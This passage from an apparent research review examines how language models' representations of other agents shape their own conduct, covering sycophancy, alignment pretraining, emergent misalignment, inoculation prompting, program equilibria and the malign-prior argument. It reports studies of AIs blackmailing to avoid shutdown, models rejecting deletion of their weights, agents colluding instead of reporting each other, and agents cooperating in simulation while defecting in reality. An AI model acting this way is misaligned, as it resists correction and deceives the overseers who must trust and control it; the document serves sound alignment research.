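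Declaring its role before each message probably helps an agent because a language model's output becomes part of its input. An agent that has just written that it is the customer is most likely to continue with a customer's message. In the same way, an approval that an agent has invented can influence what it does next. The same process also limits the remedy, because an agent that has already drifted from its role might declare the wrong one and then write a message to match. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion representations follow whoever is speaking rather than one particular party, which suggests why a model may need such reminders.

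Reminders can also cause trouble. When the researchers tried restating each agent's identity at intervals during the conversation, the conversation became disordered.

### Is sycophancy a form of leakage?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user's views even when it has good reason not to. It might be leakage. To understand a user who believes a bridge opened in 1932, the model has to represent that belief, and it might then answer from that belief instead of its own information. Alternatively, sycophancy might be a learned strategy. People tend to like agreement, so training that rewards answers people like will also reward agreement.

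The learned strategy of agreeing with the user doesn't meet the criterion for leakage. The model predicts that agreement will please the user and uses that prediction in the ordinary way to choose its response. The problem is the model's goal, so better separation between the user's beliefs and the model's own wouldn't stop it from agreeing on purpose.

Some agreement is also reasonable, since users often know things that the model doesn't. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is 80% sure of the first. The user, who is right 60% of the time on such questions, prefers the second. The odds in favour of the first answer should fall from 4 to

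4 × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7,

which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The model should become less confident but still give the first answer. Only a switch to the second would need another explanation.

Experiments on simulated users offer some indirect evidence that assistant training creates a habit of agreeableness. If representing a partner's position were enough to pull a model towards it, models without assistant training should give way too. In the study by Naous and colleagues, UserLM-8b, which had no assistant training, held to its original request more often than GPT-4o did when the assistant suggested changing the subject. The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study, most of them played by ordinary chat models, were also more accommodating than real ones. This evidence is limited because UserLM-8b and GPT-4o differ in much more than assistant training, and going along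 with a change of subject isn't the same as endorsing a false belief.

The steering experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues suggest a third route. When they increased the activity that represents anger in the other speaker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apologised. A model that apologises to a displeased user may then concede a point it was right about. The user's anger would then have influenced the answer through the model's response to it, without the model adopting the anger or the user's belief. The experiment used only a greeting, so it didn't test whether the model would give up a correct answer.

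Feedback from users can't separate these explanations. According to Anthropic, people who tried Claude Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it was mildly sycophantic, but also that it argued too much about facts. The complaints about arguing would be surprising if every belief the model represented leaked into its answers. But the two complaints may have come from different people discussing different subjects.

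A better test would vary who holds the belief and who will judge the answer. For example, researchers could tell the model that an absent stranger thinks the bridge opened in 1932, while the user has no opinion. If representing a belief affects the model's own answer, the answer should still shift towards 1932, whereas a strategy for pleasing the user shouldn't cause that shift. The stranger would need to have no special knowledge, so that the belief was only weak evidence of the opening date.

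Researchers could also have the user state a false belief and ask for the harshest possible criticism of it. A model that seeks approval should disagree with the belief, while a model that has replaced its own information with the user's belief should still make the mistake. With agents, researchers could compare what the model tells the user with what it does where the user won't see. If a user wrongly insists that a file is safe to delete, an agent that is only trying to please might agree and then secretly make a backup, while an agent that has taken on the user's belief would have no reason to make one.

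## Does learning about other agents' conduct change a model's own?

When a user's belief leaks into an answer, the effect normally ends with the conversation, because the model's weights stay the same. Training changes the weights, so anything that leaks during training can affect every later conversation, including ones that never mention the agent it came from.

If the training text contains many stories in which an AI blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down, a model could learn only that AIs in such stories do this. It would then continue the stories correctly without behaving any differently itself. But it could also learn blackmail as a habit, and resort to blackmail when a harness gives it access to someone's email.

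A language model that learns how other agents behave can easily start behaving the same way, because software treats its predictions of what the assistant will do as the assistant's actions. Before any chat training, the model can base those predictions only on what it has learned about AIs and similar characters. To learn about other agents' conduct without adopting it, the model has to distinguish the assistant from those agents.

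### Documents about AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus model-written documents, such as news articles and film summaries, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents described AIs behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The added documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios but not the other 1,503.

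| Training text | Bad choices in covered scenarios | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good conduct also improved choices in scenarios they didn't cover, so the model had learned more than the answers to specific scenarios. The documents about bad conduct had a much smaller effect, and only in the scenarios they covered, which looks more like learning facts about particular situations than acquiring a general habit.

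All four models then went through the same chat training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in later training.

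These are two-option questions, and the researchers trained each model only once. A model's answer may also show what it predicts an AI would do rather than how it would act in a real task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents in more realistic settings. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good conduct and another on the same number about bad conduct. They then trained both copies to reason about mathematics, coding and other questions.

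The two copies still differed in the expected direction on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though by less. In most of the chat tests they behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help it learn good conduct later. If so, the benefit would come from the documents' subject, not the conduct they describe.

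### Documents and stories about Claude

Anthropic reports a more lasting effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In a test that gave the model a reason and an opportunity to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

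This may be compatible with OpenAI's result. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Anthropic's documents also described a particular character and its reasons. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted.

The models did not fully apply to themselves what they had learned about Claude. They answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?", so they seem to have learned some of the material only as facts about someone called Claude. A related experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 varied the name of the AI in a research-sabotage scenario. The model misbehaved much more when the name was not Claude, perhaps because its safety training applied less strongly to other characters.

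Format also affects whether a model learns a fact or a habit. When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the documents as chats, models learned the facts less well and made up more. They suspect that when the assistant in a chat states unfamiliar information, the model may learn either that the information is true or that the assistant invents answers on that subject.

Examples of good conduct had a surprisingly small effect on their own. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

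A dataset about a third the size of the first tenth of that larger set worked equally well. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so practice in judging what somebody else should do changed what the model itself did. The quality of the advice mattered, because the misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

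The facts a model has learned can also determine which habits it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they first read different documents about how they should behave.

### Stories about people

The agent in a story doesn't have to be an AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training the finished model further on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice.

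Another model then played users who asked the assistant for help with everyday problems. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When the assistant was trained on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

Copied phrases can't explain all such effects. In another set of stories, the helper always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that suggested liking or disliking the work. The researchers then had the fine-tuned model choose between spreadsheet tasks and comforting someone, a choice no character in the stories had made. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to like them, 16% after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories.

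A further experiment tested which characters most influence the assistant. In half the stories, a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows in the same situation. The researchers also trained models with the two quirks swapped, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's quirk.

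The model had therefore learned what both characters do, and the assistant acted like whichever one it resembled at the time. Even irrelevant resemblances seem to affect its behavior. In the study's best-controlled comparison, the stories were identical except for the university named on objects such as mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant adopted quirks from characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, and from the others 21.7% of the time.

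In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people. Whether a character behaves like an assistant may therefore matter more than whether it is an AI. But most of these models learned by writing the stories in the assistant's turn, which may have tied the characters more closely to the assistant. The preference for similar characters also appeared in a base model trained on the stories as plain text, though mixing in ordinary pretraining text made the transfer much weaker. A novel among billions of other documents should have far less influence than these stories did.

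### Statements about "I"

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed models' choices without showing them any conduct. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" referred to the model's weights, the running process (its instance), its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The answers also covered what would end that self. The researchers removed every pair containing a stated or implied wish, value judgement or action.

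They then described a maintainer who wanted to end one of these things, with no effect on the quality of the work, and asked the model to approve or decline. Each version became more likely to reject the change that would end what it called "I":

| What "I" refers to | Increase in rejection, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Running instance | 52 |
| Weights | 45 |
| Model family | 27 |
| Preferences | 24 |
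| Goal | 8 |

Rejection fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the change would end something else, so this was not a general rise in resistance. The models that identified with their weights agreed to the deletion of their own copy 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, and 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. The untrained models agreed 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

A definition of "I" doesn't by itself give a model a reason to preserve anything. Hao and Ho had removed all wishes from the training data, so the tendency to resist an ending must have come from somewhere else, possibly from text in which people and fictional AIs try to survive. If so, the new definition redirected conduct learned from others towards whatever the model now called "I". Hao and Ho didn't test this.

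A matched experiment would train other models on the same statements about a different system, such as "Orion is its weights". If those models did not start protecting their own weights, the effect would depend on the statements referring to "I". Hao and Ho compared choices about the model's own deployment with choices about an unrelated deployment, but they didn't train any model on statements about another system. The results from stories suggest that such statements could also have some effect.

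*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. Training GPT-4.1 on a misaligned copy's self-descriptions made it misbehave, while training it on the original model's self-descriptions did not. However, related models can pass on traits through hidden patterns in text on any subject, an effect called *subliminal learning*, so the misconduct may have had little to do with the descriptions' content.

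Hao and Ho trained each version of their models only once, and the models only chose between answers and never acted. Some baselines are also weak. For example, the original gpt-oss-120b reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses about replacing its weights, and the rejection rates exclude the other 55. Still, the pattern across five models is good evidence that the definitions affected their choices.

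### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this spread of misalignment from a narrow task to unrelated questions *emergent misalignment*.

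*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the team's first report, includes a control experiment in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model misaligned, so writing flawed code was evidently not enough to cause the effect. It depended on what the surrounding text suggested about why the assistant was writing the code.

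Harmless training data can also cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues generalise the security-class result into a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted conduct, then omit the instruction when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the conduct, training does less to make it the model's default.

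In the simplest example, GPT-4.1 is trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learns both features. If every training example starts with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English when the instruction is absent, but still often uses capitals.

This happens because training changes a model most when the model gave the training answer a low probability. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability of *P*. One training step on a Spanish answer raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − *P*. Without an instruction, *P* might be 0.01, so 1 − *P* is 0.99. With the instruction, *P* might be 0.95, so 1 − *P* is 0.05 and the increase is about a twentieth as large. Capitals have a low probability in both cases, so the model still learns them.

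The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the models still learned the narrow behaviour but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that said the code often had subtle errors worked, while a similar one that didn't mention errors failed.

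*Teaching Claude Why* mentions the reverse technique, in which Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good conduct. This lowered misconduct more. The result fits the same explanation, because good conduct is more surprising after such an instruction.

An inoculated model can still produce the conduct. Tan and colleagues found that later instructions could bring it back fairly easily, and that even a system prompt about writing code could trigger broad misalignment. Inoculation can also weaken features that developers want. When the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it got worse at learning to use capitals, though a smaller Qwen model did not have this problem. Small changes in wording also matter, since prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

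The instruction must also be able to elicit the unwanted conduct before training begins. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction elicited the conduct, the less of it remained after training. But safety training can make a model ignore such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit either bad medical advice or wider misalignment. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

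### A persona or a resemblance?

One explanation for emergent misalignment builds on the simulator view of language models. As *Story Imprinting* summarises the Persona Selection Model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, later training selects and refines one of the model's many characters, the assistant. Each new training example is then evidence about what kind of character the assistant is:

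P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) · P(examples | character).

Suppose a helpful assistant would put a flaw in 1% of its programs without mentioning it, and a malicious one would do so in 50%. Each such program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, both assistants would supply it about equally often, so the odds barely change. The persona explanation therefore accounts for both the security-class result and inoculation.

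It also fits an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes. Models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned in other ways, but not when they had read documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character. What the models had learned about cheaters therefore affected how learning to cheat changed their other behavior. However, Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

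*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced features associated with misaligned personas back to documents in the original training text. Further training on those documents did not make models coherently misaligned, but training on questions and answers about the same topics did. One interpretation in the paper is that the model had already learned the persona in its original training, and fine-tuning attached it to the assistant's role. A simpler explanation is the change in format, since questions and answers look more like the chats in which researchers test the model.

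Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue for an explanation of this simpler kind. They used the models' internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups and reported the best layer for each model, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

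Format mattered here too, since rewriting the training examples in another one, such as bad medical advice written as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The fine-tuned models also didn't seem to share a single "evil" direction in their activations. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing a shared "evil" direction should have lowered it.

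Li, Dai and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original models prompted to behave badly for one conversation, using either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness of the answers fell with distance from the fine-tuning data, but with prompting it did not fall on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. The result rules out a persona that applies equally everywhere, but training could still select a persona more strongly in some situations than in others.

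Some of the spread may also depend on incidental details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the examples, and warned that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is.

Neither explanation, in its simplest form, easily accounts for the stories about people. Because these stories are about others, they provide no direct evidence about the assistant's character, and few characters in the original training text would talk about bees when told not to do something. But similar wording can't explain how a character's body language changes which tasks an assistant chooses. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model learns what conduct follows an internal state, such as its representation of a helpful adviser who has just been insulted. If insulting the assistant produces a similar state,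 the same conduct follows.

This explanation fits the evidence best. Like the persona explanation, it allows traits such as helpfulness to affect what spreads, but it also predicts that the effect will fade as situations become less similar. It doesn't require the model to mistake the assistant for the character. Labeling a character as human, fictional or someone else would therefore protect the assistant only if the label made the model's internal state different enough when the assistant acts.

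## Can a simulated agent steer the agent that simulates it?

Suppose a self-driving car correctly predicts that another driver will never yield, so it waits. The driver's choice affects the car only through the prediction, which is how the simulation is meant to inform the car's actions. This isn't leakage, and separating the simulation from action selection doesn't prevent it. If the driver resolved never to yield because cars would predict this and wait, the driver is steering the car. Such influence can also benefit both sides, and some programs rely on it.

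### Programs that simulate each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players defect and get 1 each.

In a *program game*, the players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One obvious program runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. If both players submit it, the programs run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by making the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, the program runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the result.

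If both players submit this program with ε at 0.05, the first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a decision takes 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, and more than 100 runs about 0.6% of the time. The last run in the chain cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate.

Against a program that always defects, the ε program cooperates only 5% of the time. The defector averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the ε program averages 0.95. More generally, if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the ε program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The opponent's average payoff is then

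(1 − *p*) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*],

because a player gains 1 by defecting and 3 when the other cooperates. This rises with *p* whenever ε is below 2/3, so always cooperating is the opponent's best choice.

Copying a simulated choice differs from the fault in the car that sometimes enacted the other driver's decision. The car acted on a random draw that wasn't part of its forecast of 0.7. Here the copied choice is the forecast, and the player submitted a copying program to give the opponent a reason to cooperate.

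The ε program also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. In the AXRP podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld was unsure how bad this is. Exploiting the unconditional cooperator could be a mistake if the other player picked it at random from a set of programs, some of which check how their opponents treat unconditional cooperators.

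Other programs cooperate without simulating their opponents. The earliest cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so one extra space in the code could end the cooperation. A later kind cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate without getting stuck in the same endless loop because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here, S is the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of S would cause both to cooperate, and the system can establish this from their code. It can therefore prove S, and each program finds the proof and cooperates.

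*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proof-based program and the ε program also cooperate with each other. Simulation is probably more practical than proof, because running a large neural network is easy, while proving much about one may be impossible.

Simulation gets harder with more players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both others 95% of the time starts 1.9 new runs on average, each of which starts another 1.9, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the chain has to end, and the program can't detect whether it is being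 simulated. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that other kinds of program can.

People outside the game may not want the programs to cooperate. For example, if two AI agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct, mutual cooperation is collusion. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible and made cooperation more likely to spread through a population of programs. A developer who relies on agents to check one another may therefore want to limit how well they can predict each other.

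### Paying to simulate

The ε program simulates its opponent for free, but real simulations take time and money. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) asked when a player would pay to simulate another. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If Bobble has instructed the AI to cooperate, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and keeps her money, so neither she nor Bobble gains anything.

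Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Neither can do better by changing strategy:

- Alice averages 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 by trusting blindly, and 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 by simulating.
- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating, and an average of $150,000 / 6 = $25,000 by defecting.

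Both are better off than before. But the old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away, still exists, so the option to simulate makes trust possible without guaranteeing it.

In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six at any cost between zero and $20,000, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The cost affects how often Bobble defects, which is 2% of the time at $2,000 and 15% at $15,000. Above $20,000, Alice never simulates.

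Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can benefit both players if it takes few enough resources and distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, it can hurt both. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, but one of them will protect the profits with a password. If the other person can simulate the choice of password, that person can steal the money. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business.

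### Choosing how to be predicted

A simulation can also benefit the simulated player at the simulator's expense. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, with the simulator's payoff first in each pair:

| | Simulated player chooses left | Simulated player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the simulated player whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. With simulation, the simulated player can choose right, knowing that the simulator will foresee this and respond with up. The simulated player's payoff rises from 1 to 2, and the simulator's falls from 2 to 1. The simulator predicts correctly and responds in its own interest, yet it would do better if it couldn't simulate. Both outcomes are equilibria if simulation is free, but only the worse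 one for the simulator remains if someone pays it a little to simulate.

Threats work in the same way. A driver who dislikes crashes would normally yield to a car that pulls out. If the driver disables their brakes, a car that can't predict this may pull out and cause a crash, but a car that simulates the driver will wait. Disabling the brakes therefore gives the driver priority at any junction where the other car simulates them.

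One proposal is for an agent to refuse to model such agents in detail. A driver has little reason to disable the brakes if no car will work out what that driver would do. But a car that follows this rule also predicts ordinary drivers less accurately. Take the payoffs from the first junction example, where going is worth 2 if the other driver yields and −10 if not, and waiting is worth −1. Suppose 10% of drivers never yield and the rest always do. A car that can tell the two groups apart averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. A car that knows only the overall percentage does best by always going, which averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8.

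The car therefore averages 0.9 less per junction when it refuses to model individual drivers. Refusing could still be worthwhile if simulation encouraged enough drivers to disable their brakes. If a share *d* of drivers never yield, the simulating car averages 2 − 3*d*, which falls below 0.8 only when *d* exceeds 40%. In this example, simulation would have to more than quadruple the share of such drivers before refusing became the better choice.

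Alternatively, the car could model drivers accurately but refuse to yield to those who have disabled their brakes to gain priority. This could deter drivers who expect the refusal, but it would cause a crash with a driver whose brakes had failed. To apply the policy safely, the car would have to know why each driver couldn't stop, which requires a more detailed model.

An agent that can recognise when it is being simulated can also influence the simulator by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in reality, so that the simulator acts on a false prediction. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this may become difficult to prevent as AI agents grow more capable. The simulated agent could also supply false source code, or change its code after sharing it.

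### Agents inside a universal prior

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a predictor could come under the influence of agents that nobody had chosen to simulate. The argument concerns the *universal prior*, an idealised starting point for predicting any sequence of observations. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and favours short programs. In a common version, the weight of a sequence *x* is

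*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and length is in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. As observations arrive, the predictor discards the programs that got them wrong and predicts with the rest. No computer can do this exactly, but the method, called Solomonoff induction, is a standard ideal in the theory of prediction.

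The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realise that decision-makers there may rely on the universal prior.
3. They can make good guesses about which parts of their own universe a short program would read out as its output, and can control those parts.
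4. They can work out what the decision-makers are likely to observe, and can therefore produce accurate predictions.
5. The programs that read out these predictions have a combined weight comparable to, or greater than, that of the programs that straightforwardly describe the decision-maker's world.

If all five conditions hold, the simulated beings can predict correctly until an important decision depends on their predictions, then make a false one that serves their aims. The decision-maker still has its own aims and reasons correctly from the forecast, but the beings control the forecast.

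The first premise is fairly plausible. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules produce very complex patterns. The last premise could hold even though a universe full of scheming beings sounds more complicated than the plain truth. The straightforward program also needs many bits to specify which camera, on which planet, supplies the observations, and the beings can save some of those bits by targeting only places where someone makes important decisions.

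Small differences in length matter a great deal here. The real figures are unknown, but suppose this targeting saves 30 bits, and a civilisation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting the plan, which adds back about 10 bits. The manipulated programs would then outweigh the straightforward one by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If they were instead 20 bits longer overall, the straightforward program would outweigh them by the same factor.

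In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic attacked the third premise by arguing that a program's output rules have no effect on the universe it computes. The inhabitants therefore can't observe which parts of their universe the program reads out, and however intelligent they are, they can only guess. Christiano replied that very few output rules would happen to read a particular camera on Earth either. The inhabitants could put the same message in many likely places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe or star-sized patterns of matter, and they only need to match more of the possible rules than the camera does. This answers the claim that the plan is impossible, but neither side could calculate what share of the rules the inhabitants or the camera would match.

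*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* raises a different objection, which is that beings in a computable universe could influence the universal prior but couldn't work out how its users would respond. No computer can calculate the prior, so the beings can't simulate anyone using it. They can simulate people who use practical approximations, but they couldn't influence those, because a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that computes a whole universe before making a prediction is extremely slow.

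One reply was that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert advising a government can guess how to win its trust without building a copy of it. This is a fair point about the ideal prior, but it doesn't show that a practical method would give slow programs much weight.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) at first thought that there was no attack at all, because if the best available reasoning implies that we may be in someone's simulation, we should take the possibility seriously. Wyeth later came to think that the universal prior is mistaken because it doesn't include the assumption that the predictor exists inside the world it is predicting. It therefore assigns too low a probability to observations coming from a robot or a brain rather than, say, the inside of a star. Hypotheses in which someone deliberately targets decision-makers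 then get too much credit for explaining where the observations come from.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the beings' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. Each time a crucial moment passes without interference, the hypothesis that someone will interfere also becomes less probable.

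In the comments on Wyeth's article, one reader suggested that a better decision theory could solve the problem. The beings will only simulate an agent if doing so changes what it does, so they have no reason to simulate one that would ignore them. This again relies on refusing to give in to threats. Another reader replied that the agent wouldn't recognise these hypotheses as hostile. It would just believe that certain actions had terrible results, and it can't choose sensibly while ignoring its own beliefs. Refusing threats works when the agent can identify who is threatening it, so it seems much less useful here.

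Mathematical guarantees on prediction error don't rule out steering by a simulated agent. Solomonoff induction has a limit on its total prediction error, which depends on the length of the shortest program that predicts well, but the limit doesn't determine when the errors occur. A hostile program could predict perfectly for years and then make one serious error when it would do the most harm.

### Predicting a hostile author

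A language model may come under a hostile agent's influence without simulating a universe, which would take far more computation than the fixed amount it does for each token. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that accurately predicts what text would appear in the world under given conditions. A user might prompt it with the title of a brilliant future paper on AI safety and have it predict the contents.

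The most likely author of such a paper may be a hostile AI. An accurate prediction would then reproduce what that AI would have written, including subtle errors or manipulation, and the user might act on it. If software used the model as an agent and acted on the predicted text, the text could take effect without persuading anyone.

The danger grows with the quality of the work requested. Suppose hostile AIs write 1% of papers on a subject and people write the rest. If half of the AIs' papers are brilliant, compared with one in 1,000 of the people's, the probability that a brilliant paper comes from a hostile AI is

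(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the user asks only for a competent paper, and all of the AIs' papers but only half of the people's are competent, the figure is about 2%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for work that skilled people could plausibly have produced, and adding details to the prompt that make a human author more likely. These precautions make the model safer, but they rule out the superhuman work that people might most want from it.

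One objection is that a model can't reproduce an author much more capable than itself. It may produce only a convincing imitation of a brilliant paper, without the hidden manipulation. That would reduce the danger, but the paper would also be useless. A second objection is that a hostile AI would write for its own readers, so its text might have little effect on a user who reads a prediction of it. But an AI that expected people to predict its writing could write with them in mind, just as the driver disabled the brakes with the car's prediction in mind.

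The strongest reason for doubt is that today's chat models are no longer pure predictors. Training has taught them to answer as a particular assistant, regardless of who would most likely have written the text. However, experiments by Tice and colleagues showed that this training doesn't completely erase the effects of what a model has read about other AIs.

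## Which architectures and training methods keep modelling and action apart?

An accurate forecast can give another agent influence over the agent that makes it. No internal barrier prevents this, but a barrier can block the other routes from a simulation to an action. Designs differ in how much machinery modelling and action selection share, from two networks with no weights in common to a single language model that reads, predicts and acts in one conversation.

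### Networks that only observe

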